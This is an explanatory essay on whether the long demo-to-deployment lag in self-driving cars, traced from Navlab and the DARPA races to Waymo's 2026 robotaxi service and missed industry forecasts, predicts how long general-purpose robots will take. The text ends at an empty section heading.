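# Self-driving cars as a reference class for general-purpose robotics timelines

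## The argument from self-driving cars to robots

Forecasters often use the history of self-driving cars to estimate how soon general-purpose robots will arrive. A general-purpose robot can do many different physical tasks in places nobody has prepared for it, whether or not it has a humanlike body. Companies have begun to release videos of robots doing some of these tasks. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, has filmed its robot folding towels. Folding is hard because cloth keeps changing shape and, as Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains, has no single correct place to grip. Forecasters want to know how many years will pass between that video and a robot that can fold laundry unattended in any home.

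Self-driving cars performed convincingly in demonstrations for engineers and journalists long before anyone could hail one with an empty driver's seat. The demo-to-deployment lag is the time between a convincing demonstration and routine service without a human standing by. Some forecasters expect this lag to be at least as long for robots as it was for cars.

### Forecasting from past cases

The method behind this comparison goes back to *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), which distinguishes two kinds of evidence. Case data describe the thing being predicted, such as the plot and author of a new novel, while distributional data describe how similar things turned out, such as the sales of novels in general. People rely on case data and neglect distributional data, which makes them too optimistic when they plan projects. This error is known as the planning fallacy. For example,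 a building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but if ten independent mishaps each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding them all is only 35%.

Later work named these habits the inside view and the outside view. The inside view is a forecast from the details of the case, and the outside view is a forecast from how similar cases, called the reference class, turned out. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) illustrates the difference with a team that Kahneman joined in 1976 to write a high-school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished about eight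 years later. Kahneman later conceded in McKinsey Quarterly that this informal survey fell short of scientific standards, but it was still more accurate than any of the team's guesses.

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure in five steps. The forecaster picks a class, estimates its average and spread, makes an intuitive guess about the new case, judges how well such guesses usually track outcomes, and then pulls the guess toward the class average:

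corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (guess − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between guesses and outcomes. The forecaster should use the average if ρ is 0 and the guess if ρ is 1. If an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies in a category that averages 4,000, and ρ is 0.6, the forecast should be 8,800. The same calculation works for robots, here with invented numbers. Suppose comparable technologies took 15 years on average to get from demonstration to service, and a roboticist guesses 5. The corrected forecast is 9 years if ρ is 0.6 and 13 years if ρ is 0.2, so it depends heavily on how well roboticists' guesses correlate with outcomes.

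Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the procedure into a practical method called reference-class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes its first use in project management, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Britain later required it for cost estimates of new government-sponsored transport projects, according to *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 studies. Most of the comparisons in the review favour the method over conventional estimates, though in one construction study it outperformed other methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Critics of the method argue that big projects overrun because they are complex and uncertain, and that estimators err toward pessimism as well as optimism.

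The main difficulty is deciding which cases are similar enough, because any case belongs to many classes with different outcomes. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. For example, a computerised railway signalling system is both a rail project and an IT project. Rail projects overrun their budgets by 40% on average and IT projects by 73%, according to figures that Cantarelli and colleagues collect. Narrowing the class makes its cases more alike but leaves too few of them. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* argues that the subjectivist interpretation, which treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief, has its own version of the problem, as do the other standard interpretations. Roth and Tolbert's *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* shows that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but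 cannot solve it for an individual case.

A forecaster could class general-purpose robots with household appliances, factory machinery or AI software, and would get a different arrival date from each. Kahneman and Tversky gave the time a novel product takes to reach the market as an example of a quantity with no obvious reference class. Their remedy was to compare a different quantity. Development projects in different technologies have little in common in absolute cost, but one can compare the percentage by which they overran. The argument from driving similarly uses the lag after a demonstration instead of the calendar date.

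### How the two machines turn sensing into motion

A car is driverless when it operates without anyone inside who is responsible for driving. A person elsewhere may still help. In remote assistance, that person responds to a request from the car or suggests a path, while the car controls its own motion. In teleoperation, the person controls the motion directly.

Self-driving cars have traditionally used a modular stack, which is software split into separately built parts. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) feed a perception module, which picks out lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. A prediction module estimates where the vehicles and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. A planning module chooses a path and a speed, and a control module converts them into steering, throttle and braking. The cycle repeats many times a second. Newer designs replace some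 or all of these modules with an end-to-end policy, which is a single trained network, or a chain of networks trained together, that turns sensor input into motion.

No driverless car works everywhere. Each is designed for certain roads, areas, speeds and weather, which together are called its operational design domain. One service might cover part of a city, avoid motorways and shut down in heavy snow. A company can therefore launch long before its cars can handle every road, and the date when driverless cars "arrived" depends on how large a domain one requires.

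Many of the new robots run on a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Engineers first train the model on images and text, which gives it some general knowledge of objects and instructions, and then train it to output robot actions. Figure's *Helix* describes a VLA with two parts. The slow part works on high-level goals and sends the fast part a compressed numerical summary of what it sees and what the robot should do. The fast part turns that summary into exact movements 200 times a second, so it can correct a grip as the object shifts. In the version described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the fast part uses cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips and measurements of the robot's posture to control every joint in the legs, torso, head, arms, wrists and fingers. A car's software, by comparison, has to choose little more than a steering angle and a speed.

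### The premises

With these terms the argument fits in four premises. Manipulation here means changing the world by grasping, moving, assembling or handling objects.

1. Driverless cars and general-purpose robots are both machines that must act reliably in an open physical world, where nobody can list in advance everything they will meet.
2. In driving, routine service came many years after convincing demonstrations, because companies had to master rare situations.
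3. Manipulation is now at the demonstration stage.
4. Manipulation is no easier than driving in the respects that caused the delay.

Therefore general-purpose robots will probably take as long as driverless cars did to get from demonstration to routine service, or longer.

Premise 2 contains a fact, the lag, and an explanation for it, the long tail of situations that are each rare but together common enough to decide whether a system is reliable. If a thousand kinds of odd event each occur once in 100,000 miles, a car meets one every 100 miles on average, so an hour-long demonstration may show none. Engineers measure progress against the tail in nines of reliability. Each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, as from 99% success to 99.9%. The conclusion depends on the explanation as well as the lag. If the lag came mostly from regulators, or from investors losing patience, robots might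 escape it even though their own tail is just as long.

The length of the lag also depends on which demonstration it is measured from. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum, attended a talk in 1987 about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich, and first rode in a Google self-driving car in 2012. Either could count as the convincing demonstration, and the choice changes the lag by 25 years.

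Premise 3 has the same problem. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a robot video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot do. In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose models for robots, says the field's biggest challenge is generalization, which means doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. Figure's test of its robots in 30 homes they had not trained in is a better guide than any video. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that they succeeded in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. That is fast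 progress, but the robots are still well short of doing chores unsupervised, so "demonstration stage" seems a fair description.

Most of the dispute concerns premise 4. Matthias Plappert, a robot-learning researcher formerly at OpenAI, applies the argument directly to manipulation, which he considers harder than driving. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead the AI team behind Tesla's driver-assistance system, draws the same lesson from driving for AI in general. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, disagrees. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he gave a median estimate of five years for robots that can run a household. He responded to the comparison with driving by saying that machine learning has improved greatly since 2009 and that robots can recover from many of their mistakes, though he granted that manipulation is in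 some ways "a much, much harder problem".

Some of this disagreement is about what to forecast. Levine cares less about when the robot is finished than about when a data flywheel starts, a loop in which deployed robots gather experience that improves the model, which allows more deployment. A robot that does one useful job in one kind of building could start this loop. One forecaster may predict that such a robot will appear soon, while another predicts a long wait for a robot that can keep house unsupervised, and both may be right.

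Brooks reaches the pessimistic conclusion for different reasons. Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) compares the slow growth of robotaxi fleets with the current enthusiasm for humanoids. The essay emphasises supply chains, customer support and the labour of scaling up, and gives little weight to rare situations, so it supports a long wait but not the explanation in premise 2. When a reader suggested that technology cycles are getting shorter, Brooks answered that people in every one of the essay's examples had also believed their time was different. Flyvbjerg calls that belief uniqueness bias, and the record of overrunning projects gives reason to distrust it. But as a general rule, Brooks's answer would dismiss a real difference between two technologies as readily as an imagined one, and reference-class forecasting works only when someone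 has checked that the cases are alike.

### A class with one member

The argument from self-driving cars uses a reference class that contains only one technology. By comparison, a study included in the review by Cantarelli and colleagues checked 25 road projects in Hong Kong against 863 similar projects, and even the curriculum expert in Israel could recall a number of teams.

The several firms that pursued self-driving cars are not independent cases, because they hired engineers from one another, drew on the same advances in machine learning, bought similar sensors and depended on the mood of the same investors. Positively correlated cases provide less information than the same number of independent ones. For estimating an average, n cases with an average correlation of r are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent cases. Ten firms whose delays had a correlation of 0.8 would be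 equivalent to about 1.2 independent firms.

With a single case, the five-step procedure fails at the second step, because the class average is just the driving lag and there is no spread to measure. Kahneman and Tversky caution that sparse data make estimates of the extremes unreliable, and the extremes matter here, since robots could arrive in three years or in forty. The class also includes no failures, whereas two in five of the curriculum teams never finished. People cite driving because service did eventually arrive, so the comparison leaves out technologies that gave good demonstrations but never entered service.

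A reference class of one still carries some information. It refutes the assumption that routine service must follow within a year or two of a convincing demonstration. It also gives a crude forecast. If the lags for cars and robots were random draws from the same distribution, robots would have a 50% chance of taking longer than cars did. Anyone who puts that chance well above 50% is relying on premise 4, which belongs to the inside view because it is a claim about the details of manipulation.

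## What happened in driving, from the DARPA races to robotaxi service

The record of self-driving cars begins in university laboratories in the mid-1980s, and by late 2026 the cars were carrying paying passengers in 15 American metropolitan areas. For forecasting, the conditions at each step matter as much as the dates. Most steps removed one condition that had made the previous step easier, such as an empty road, a driver ready to take the wheel or a hand-picked passenger.

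### Cars that steered themselves

In 1986 Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh built Navlab, a van full of computers that navigated with a camera and a laser scanner. *ALVINN* (1989), by Dean Pomerleau, then a student there, describes a small neural network that steered the van. The network took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser laser image as input and output a steering direction, so it was already an end-to-end policy, though it controlled only the steering. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 simulated road images. The van then followed a 400-metre path through the campus woods in sunny weather at half a metre per second, slower than walking pace.

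Ernst Dickmanns's group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich was the first to reach highway speed, using computers too slow to analyse whole video images in real time. Its software kept a running estimate of the road's curve and the vehicle's position, and used it to predict where the lane edges would appear in the next frame. It searched only those areas, then used the prediction error to correct the estimate. In 1987 a van using this method drove itself at 96 km/h on an empty stretch of autobahn. In 1995 the group's Mercedes sedan travelled from Munich to Denmark in ordinary traffic, overtaking other cars and reaching 175 km/h. It drove itself for about 95% of the distance, and its longest stretch without human help was 158 km.

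The same year, Pomerleau and Todd Jochem crossed the United States from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98% of the way, while they worked the pedals. That would not be enough for a taxi with no driver aboard, which would have to steer the other 52 miles as well.

### The DARPA races

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held races on closed courses for vehicles with no one inside. The first, in March 2004, offered $1 million for crossing 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Two hours before the start, each team received the route as a list of GPS points, so the vehicles only had to work out how to get from one point to the next without hitting anything. No vehicle finished. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went the farthest, covering about 7.4 miles before it got stuck on an embankment at a hairpin bend.

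Nineteen months later DARPA ran the race again over 132 miles, with a $2 million prize. Five vehicles finished, and all but one of the 23 starters went farther than Sandstorm had gone the year before. Stanley, a Volkswagen entered by Stanford University, won in 6 hours 54 minutes, averaging 19 miles an hour.

*Stanley* (2006), by Sebastian Thrun and colleagues, describes how the car detected obstacles. Lasers on the roof measured the height of the ground ahead, and the software marked an obstacle wherever two neighbouring measurements differed too much in height. But the car pitched on rough tracks, and small errors in its estimated tilt produced false obstacles. The team therefore had the software discount height differences between measurements taken at different moments. They set the amount of discounting using data recorded while a person drove the car through the desert, treating the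 ground under the wheels as free of obstacles.

The lasers detected obstacles reliably only to about 22 metres, which limited the safe speed to 25 miles an hour. Stanley used its camera to look farther ahead. The software learned the colours of the ground that the lasers had just found to be drivable, then searched the rest of the image for matching colours. If the road looked clear well ahead, the car sped up. The software kept updating its colour model as the surface changed from gravel to dried mud, so nobody had to describe every kind of desert track beforehand.

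The first two races, held in the desert, had no traffic, and DARPA's officials paused vehicles by radio to keep them apart. The third, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, added moving cars, including ordinary sedans driven by professionals. On a disused air force base in California, 11 teams had to cover about 60 miles in six hours while obeying traffic law. Their vehicles had to take turns at four-way stops, merge, park and find another way when a road was blocked. Six teams finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won in a little over four hours, using modular software in which one layer chose the route, another made decisions such as when to enter an intersection, and a third planned the exact path. Although the streets had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, the MIT and Cornell cars collided at low speed.

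### From Google's test drives to paid rides

Google started its self-driving project in January 2009 under Thrun and hired engineers from both the Stanford and the Carnegie Mellon teams. The company's founders challenged the team to complete ten routes on public roads in California, each about 100 miles long. A route counted once the car had driven all of it without the safety driver taking over. The team completed all ten in 2010.

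That was an impressive result, but the car had to complete each route without help only once. If a car needs help once every 100 miles on average, at random moments, its chance of completing a 100-mile route without help is e⁻¹, or 37%, so it would pass after about three tries on average. A service that drives a million miles a week with the same car would need help 10,000 times a week. Completing the ten routes showed that the car could handle typical Californian roads, but gave little evidence of how often it would fail.

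In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through suburban Austin in a small Google prototype that had no steering wheel or pedals. This was the project's first ride on public roads with nobody aboard who could drive. The car made one short trip on quiet streets at no more than 25 miles an hour. A year later Google's parent company, Alphabet, spun the project off as Waymo.

Waymo began testing minivans with an empty driver's seat in October 2017 in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix with wide streets and little rain. At first an employee rode in the back and could press a button to make the car pull over. The company started charging passengers in December 2018, but put a safety driver back in the front seat for that service. Even in early 2020 only 5 to 10% of its rides were driverless, and those went to a small group of customers who had signed confidentiality agreements.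 Routine service began in October 2020, when Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in about 50 square miles of the Phoenix suburbs.

San Francisco, which is hilly, foggy and crowded, took almost four more years. Waymo began giving driverless rides there to its own employees in 2022. In August 2023, Waymo and its rival Cruise, which General Motors later closed, won permission to charge the public. Waymo dropped its San Francisco waiting list in June 2024 and opened Los Angeles to everyone that November. In 2025, it launched in Austin and Atlanta through Uber's app. Expansion then sped up. Waymo had opened in five metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 and added ten more by mid-September 2026.

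### Waymo in late 2026

Published counts of Waymo's service areas vary because the company launched so often. Quartz (2026) listed 11 in July 2026. Denver, San Diego and Tampa joined on 1 September, when Waymo (2026) gave the total as 14. The same day, Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, gave the total as 13 above a table that listed 14. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo débarque à Las Vegas avec ses taxis sans conducteur*, reported that Las Vegas became the fifteenth on 14 September, and Waymo's *Where you can go* lists the same 15. In October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone could now ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. This brought the number of areas open to everyone to 13, with only Denver and Las Vegas still admitting riders gradually.

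The operational design domain still covers only about 0.05% of the land area of the United States, though a far larger share of the population lives there. The areas in Herger's table, taken from Bloomberg, add up to about 1,600 square miles, and Waymo added nearly 250 more at the end of October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). More than half of the cars were in California in September, while Denver, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa had only dozens each.

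In October 2026, Waymo's fleet numbered about 4,000 cars. Waymo plans to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027, partly with $5 billion it borrowed that October (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). It also reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). Its cars had passed 300 million autonomous miles by late October (Fraga, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, 2026), and they add about 50 million a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026).

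Waymo's paid rides grew very quickly and then almost stopped growing. Weekly rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*), doubling about every six and a half months. In December 2025, Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) described the company as on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, and its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana repeated the target in February (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026). At the earlier rate of doubling, Waymo would have reached a million in about October, but on 4 November the investment researchers at Sacra (2026) still put the number at "more than 500,000".

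California's figures allow a closer estimate, because the state requires robotaxi companies to report their trips. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The state accounts for roughly two-thirds of Waymo's miles and somewhat under three-fifths of its cars. Dividing by those shares gives between 535,000 and 630,000 rides a week nationwide. Herger's guess of 4 million a month, or over 900,000 a week, looks much too high. The forecasting company FutureSearch gives a median of 650,000 for the next figure Alphabet reports, with a 25% chance of more than 780,000. With less than four weeks of the year left, Waymo will almost certainly miss its target.

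The rest of the California data is mixed. In the third quarter of 2026 Waymo completed 4.08 million rides in the state, 3% fewer than in the second. It averaged around 288,000 rides a week in July and August, while its cars were off the freeways or only gradually returning to them. September was the busiest month on record, 50% above September 2025. The average ride with a passenger aboard also grew from 3.93 miles to 4.25.

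Meanwhile the cars drove 33.3 million miles in California during the quarter, 18% more than in the previous one, and 47.9% of those miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1%. Any taxi has to drive empty to its next customer, but miles driven with no ride assigned rose by half that quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that Waymo may be moving cars into position for new areas, or that the freeway pause may have left cars badly spread out. Empty miles give the software as much road experience as occupied ones, so total mileage is a fair measure of testing, but it overstates how much transport the service provides. Waymo's term for driverless miles, "rider-only", is misleading here because nearly half of them in California have no rider.

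The business still loses money. The Alphabet division made up of Waymo and several smaller ventures lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

### Other driverless services

Amazon's Zoox runs a box-shaped vehicle with seats that face each other and no steering wheel. Zoox began offering free public rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 and has charged for rides there since August 2026, as Loupia notes. It also carries passengers in San Francisco, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that it plans to test in Austin and Miami. Tesla also runs a robotaxi service, which began in Austin.

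China has the only other services on anything like Waymo's scale. Baidu, the search company, reported 3.1 million driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025, about three times as many as a year earlier, and more than 250,000 in a single week that October. Pony.ai had close to 1,000 robotaxis at that time and licences for driverless service in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. These companies have also taken their cars to the Gulf, where another Chinese firm, WeRide, began driverless commercial rides with Uber in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. The world total is probably around a million rides a week, but this is only a rough guess because the Chinese figures are a year older than Waymo's.

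Driverless trucks are several years behind robotaxis. Aurora, a company whose co-founder Chris Urmson once led Google's self-driving project, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in May 2025 with nobody in the cab. Within weeks the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked for a person in the driver's seat, and Aurora agreed to an observer who does not drive. By October 2025 Aurora's trucks had covered about 100,000 driverless miles. Waymo's fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it covers that distance in about four hours. Motorway driving involves fewer kinds of situation than city driving, but a loaded truck at full speed needs much more room to stop, so its sensors have to detect hazards from farther away.

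### How small the service is

Waymo gives 500,000 rides a week, or 26 million a year. Americans make roughly 227 billion car trips a year, according to the AAA Foundation's *American Driving Survey* for 2022, so about one trip in 9,000 is a Waymo ride. Its share of distance is smaller. Waymo's cars drive 200 million miles a year, including those without passengers, which is about one in every 16,000 vehicle miles in the United States. Even in California, where the company is strongest, they drive about one in every 2,400 vehicle miles.

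Waymo would need to provide almost 90 times as many rides as it does now to carry 1% of American car trips. That would take about three and a half years if rides kept doubling as fast as they did from 2024 to early 2026, and far longer at the pace since March. Someone in Phoenix or San Francisco can therefore reasonably regard driverless cars as a finished product, even though they still carry too few trips to matter in national statistics. The table below lists the milestones and the human help still involved at each.

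| Date | Milestone | Human help that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Dickmanns's van drives at 96 km/h on an autobahn | Safety driver aboard; no other traffic |
| 1995 | Munich to Denmark, about 95% automated | Driver took over for about 5% of the distance |
| 1995 | Pittsburgh to San Diego, 98% automated steering | Driver worked the pedals and steered 52 miles |
| March 2004 | First DARPA race: best distance 7.4 of 142 miles | Nobody aboard; route supplied as GPS points |
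| October 2005 | Second DARPA race: five vehicles finish 132 miles | Nobody aboard; officials kept vehicles apart |
| November 2007 | Urban Challenge: six cars finish about 60 miles in mock city traffic | Nobody aboard; closed course without pedestrians |
| 2010 | Google completes ten 100-mile routes on public roads | Safety driver ready; one clean run per route was enough |
| October 2015 | First Google ride on public roads with nobody aboard who could drive, in Austin | One passenger on a short trip in quiet streets |
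| October 2017 | Waymo tests with an empty driver's seat near Phoenix | Employee in the back with a stop button |
| December 2018 | Waymo charges for rides near Phoenix | Safety driver in front |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public near Phoenix | Remote assistance |
| June 2024 | Waymo opens San Francisco to everyone | Remote assistance |
| May 2025 | Aurora hauls freight without a driver in Texas | Observer in the driver's seat within weeks |
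| November 2025 | WeRide and Uber start driverless commercial rides in Abu Dhabi | Remote assistance |
| March 2026 | Waymo reaches 500,000 paid rides a week | Remote assistance |
| September 2026 | Waymo opens its fifteenth metropolitan area, Las Vegas | Remote assistance |

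## What was promised, and how long the lag was

Most of the industry's leaders expected driverless service to arrive years before it did. In September 2012, California's governor visited Google to sign a bill that let companies test driverless cars on public roads. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said at the signing that you could "count on one hand" the years until people would be able to experience the cars, which meant 2017 at the latest, according to Mountain View Voice's *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars* (2012). Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, eight years after Brin's prediction.

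Carmakers soon announced their own dates. Nissan (2013) promised commercially viable self-driving in several models by 2020. Ford said in an August 2016 press release, reprinted by Electrek (2016), that it would have a high-volume, fully autonomous ride-sharing vehicle in 2021. In November 2017, General Motors told investors that, at its current rate of progress, it would launch self-driving vehicles "at scale" in big cities in 2019 with no backup driver, according to the Associated Press' *GM to launch self-driving vehicles in big US cities in 2019*. GM's president, Dan Ammann, said passenger safety would determine when the driver could be removed, Fortune (2017) reported. GM's subsidiary Cruise later ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, but GM suspended them in late 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and closed the business in December 2024.

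*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces a list of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had come true. Brooks keeps the list as a reminder of the hype, so it is not a random sample of what people in the industry believed.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made more of these forecasts than anyone else. In late 2014 he said the technology was five or six years away. By December 2015 he had cut that to about two years, plus at least another year for regulators (Korosec 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*). In April 2019 he told investors to expect more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 (CBS News, *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*). From late 2018 to 2025 he nearly always expected success within about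 a year.

Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, and Tesla removed the monitors from some cars only in 2026. Full autonomy, even in this limited form, took about twice as long as Musk predicted in 2014 and about five times as long as he predicted in 2015. By October 2026 Tesla's robotaxis had driven 3.3 million miles without a supervisor, which is less than Waymo's fleet drives in a week.

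A few forecasts were not overly optimistic. Korosec mentions that in 2015 Google hoped to commercialise its technology by 2020, and it did, though only near Phoenix. In *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2024), Paul Perrone, who founded a company that builds autonomous vehicles, does not expect robotaxi services that need little or no remote help until 2051, or broad use until 2081.

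Perrone's dates depend heavily on one assumption. He assumes that the failure rate falls as a power of the total test miles R:

failure rate = α × s × R^(−β)

Here α is a starting failure rate (0.0001), s is the number of deaths in a fatal robotaxi crash (2), and β is the speed of learning (0.4). With these values, reaching one failure per 100 million miles takes 20,000^(1/0.4), or about 57 billion, miles. That is more than 50 years of testing at a billion miles a year. If β were 0.5, it would take 400 million miles, or under five months. The date would then depend on Perrone's separate estimate of the computing power required, and broad use would come about 30 years sooner. He did not fit β to robotaxi data, so the forecast is much less certain than its precise years make it seem.

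| Made in | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Brin: public can experience the cars within five years | Three years late |
| August 2013 | Nissan: self-driving in several models by 2020 | Missed |
| Late 2014 | Musk: technology ready in five or six years | Missed |
| December 2015 | Musk: complete autonomy in about two years | Missed |
| December 2015 | Google: commercial service by 2020 | Met near Phoenix |
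| August 2016 | Ford: high-volume autonomous ride-sharing vehicle in 2021 | Missed |
| October 2016 | Musk: Los Angeles to New York without touching the controls by the end of 2017 | Missed |
| November 2017 | GM: launch at scale in 2019 | Missed; GM closed Cruise in 2024 |
| January 2018 | Brooks: no driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city before 2032 | Waymo has offered something close in San Francisco since 2024 |
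| January 2018 | Brooks: no driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Likely to hold |
| April 2019 | Musk: over a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020 |
| 2020 to 2023 | Musk: full self-driving by the end of the year, in each of the four years | Missed each time |
| December 2024 | Perrone: robotaxi service with minimal remote help in 2051 | Not yet due |
| July 2025 | Musk: robotaxis for half the US population by the end of 2025 | Missed |
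| January 2026 | Musk: dozens of major cities by the end of 2026 | Eight cities without a supervisor in November |

### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks made his predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year, and it is correct even if the event happens decades later or never. For example, he predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so the prediction is safe, though Brooks now calls it too optimistic. The scorecard is therefore a good test of whether he was too pessimistic, but a poor test of how close his dates were.

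The hardest prediction to score is Brooks's for 2032, about taxis that pick up and drop off passengers anywhere within their area. In the January 2026 scorecard, he grants that Waymo has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He still does not mark the prediction wrong, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. He also notes that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house.

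In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (mid-2026), Brooks relaxed the definition for the 50-city prediction to include services with remote helpers, though not those with a safety driver in a front seat. He also declared the prediction correct 18 months early, reasoning that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then quintuple in a year. Waymo had tripled to 15 metropolitan areas by September, and some of these contain more than one of the 100 biggest cities. The San Francisco area, for example, includes San Jose. Brooks will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

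Brooks was fair to relax the definition there, because doing so made his own prediction easier to refute. But he keeps the strict definition for his 2032 prediction, which would be wrong under the relaxed one. He was eight years too pessimistic about San Francisco if services with remote helpers count. If they do not, his prediction stands, but nobody has yet launched a driverless taxi service anywhere. Either standard is defensible, as long as the forecaster also applies it to robots. Someone who says Waymo is not driverless because it has remote staff should not call a household robot autonomous if a remote worker helps it load the dishwasher.

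### How long the lag was

Karpathy calls the lag the "demo-to-product gap". In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Patel, he recalled that a friend at Google's self-driving project gave him a faultless ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, and that he thought the product was very close. He expects the gap to be large wherever failures have serious consequences, since each added nine of reliability takes about as much work as the one before. He is least impressed by demos a company has prepared for visitors, and slightly more impressed by those a visitor can interact with. He also denies that the gap has closed for cars, and says self-driving will have arrived when people no longer need a driver's licence.

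The table gives the lag in years from each of five demonstrations to four milestones that could count as the finish. The last column is extrapolated from Waymo's roughly 500,000 rides a week, which would have to double 12 times to make up half of American car trips. That would happen in about 2033 at Waymo's pace from 2024 to early 2026, or in about 2039 at one doubling a year.

| Demonstration | First ride with nobody aboard who could drive (2015) | Driverless rides open to the public (2020) | Ten metropolitan areas (2026) | Half of US car trips (2033 or later) |
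|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986: Carnegie Mellon's Navlab | 29 | 34 | 40 | 47 or more |
| 1995: long drives in Europe and the US | 20 | 25 | 31 | 38 or more |
| 2007: Urban Challenge | 8 | 13 | 19 | 26 or more |
| 2010: Google's ten routes | 5 | 10 | 16 | 23 or more |
| 2014: Karpathy's ride | 1 | 6 | 12 | 19 or more |

The lag in the 2010 row is a year longer if counted from 2009, when Google's project started. If remote helpers count as humans standing by, the lag has not ended.

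The lag estimates range from 1 to 47 years, but some rely on poor milestones. Navlab was slower than a pedestrian in its early tests, so it showed little of what a taxi has to do, and the 2015 ride was a single short trip. Karpathy's ride came four years after Google's cars had completed their ten routes, so it marks only when one visitor was convinced. The Urban Challenge and the ten routes are better starting points because the cars drove complete routes among other traffic. The best end points are the launches of services that the public could use, whether in one area or in ten. Measured between these points, the lag is 10 to 19 years.

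Brooks distinguishes four time scales, which help explain why people choose such different start and end dates. He says a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype spreads much faster. He saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, but a year later almost all the AI advertisements there were for agents. Deployment at scale takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware. Reshaping an economy takes over 50 years of deployment at scale. Brooks thinks people make bad forecasts when they mix up these scales, for instance by expecting deployment to move as fast as hype.

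Driving fits the scheme fairly well. Dickmanns's van reached highway speed 20 years before the Urban Challenge, and 19 years after that race, robotaxis still carry a tiny share of trips. If deployment at scale began in 2020, the scheme would place the economic effects in the 2070s. But Brooks picked his own examples, and he admits that SpaceX's Falcon 9 surprised him. The rocket went from 46 total launches to 582 in eight years, which he calculates as 38% annual growth and calls very high for any complex technology. Waymo's rides grew several times faster until March 2026, though from a small base, so a service built on hardware can grow very fast for a while.

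### Why the dates were wrong

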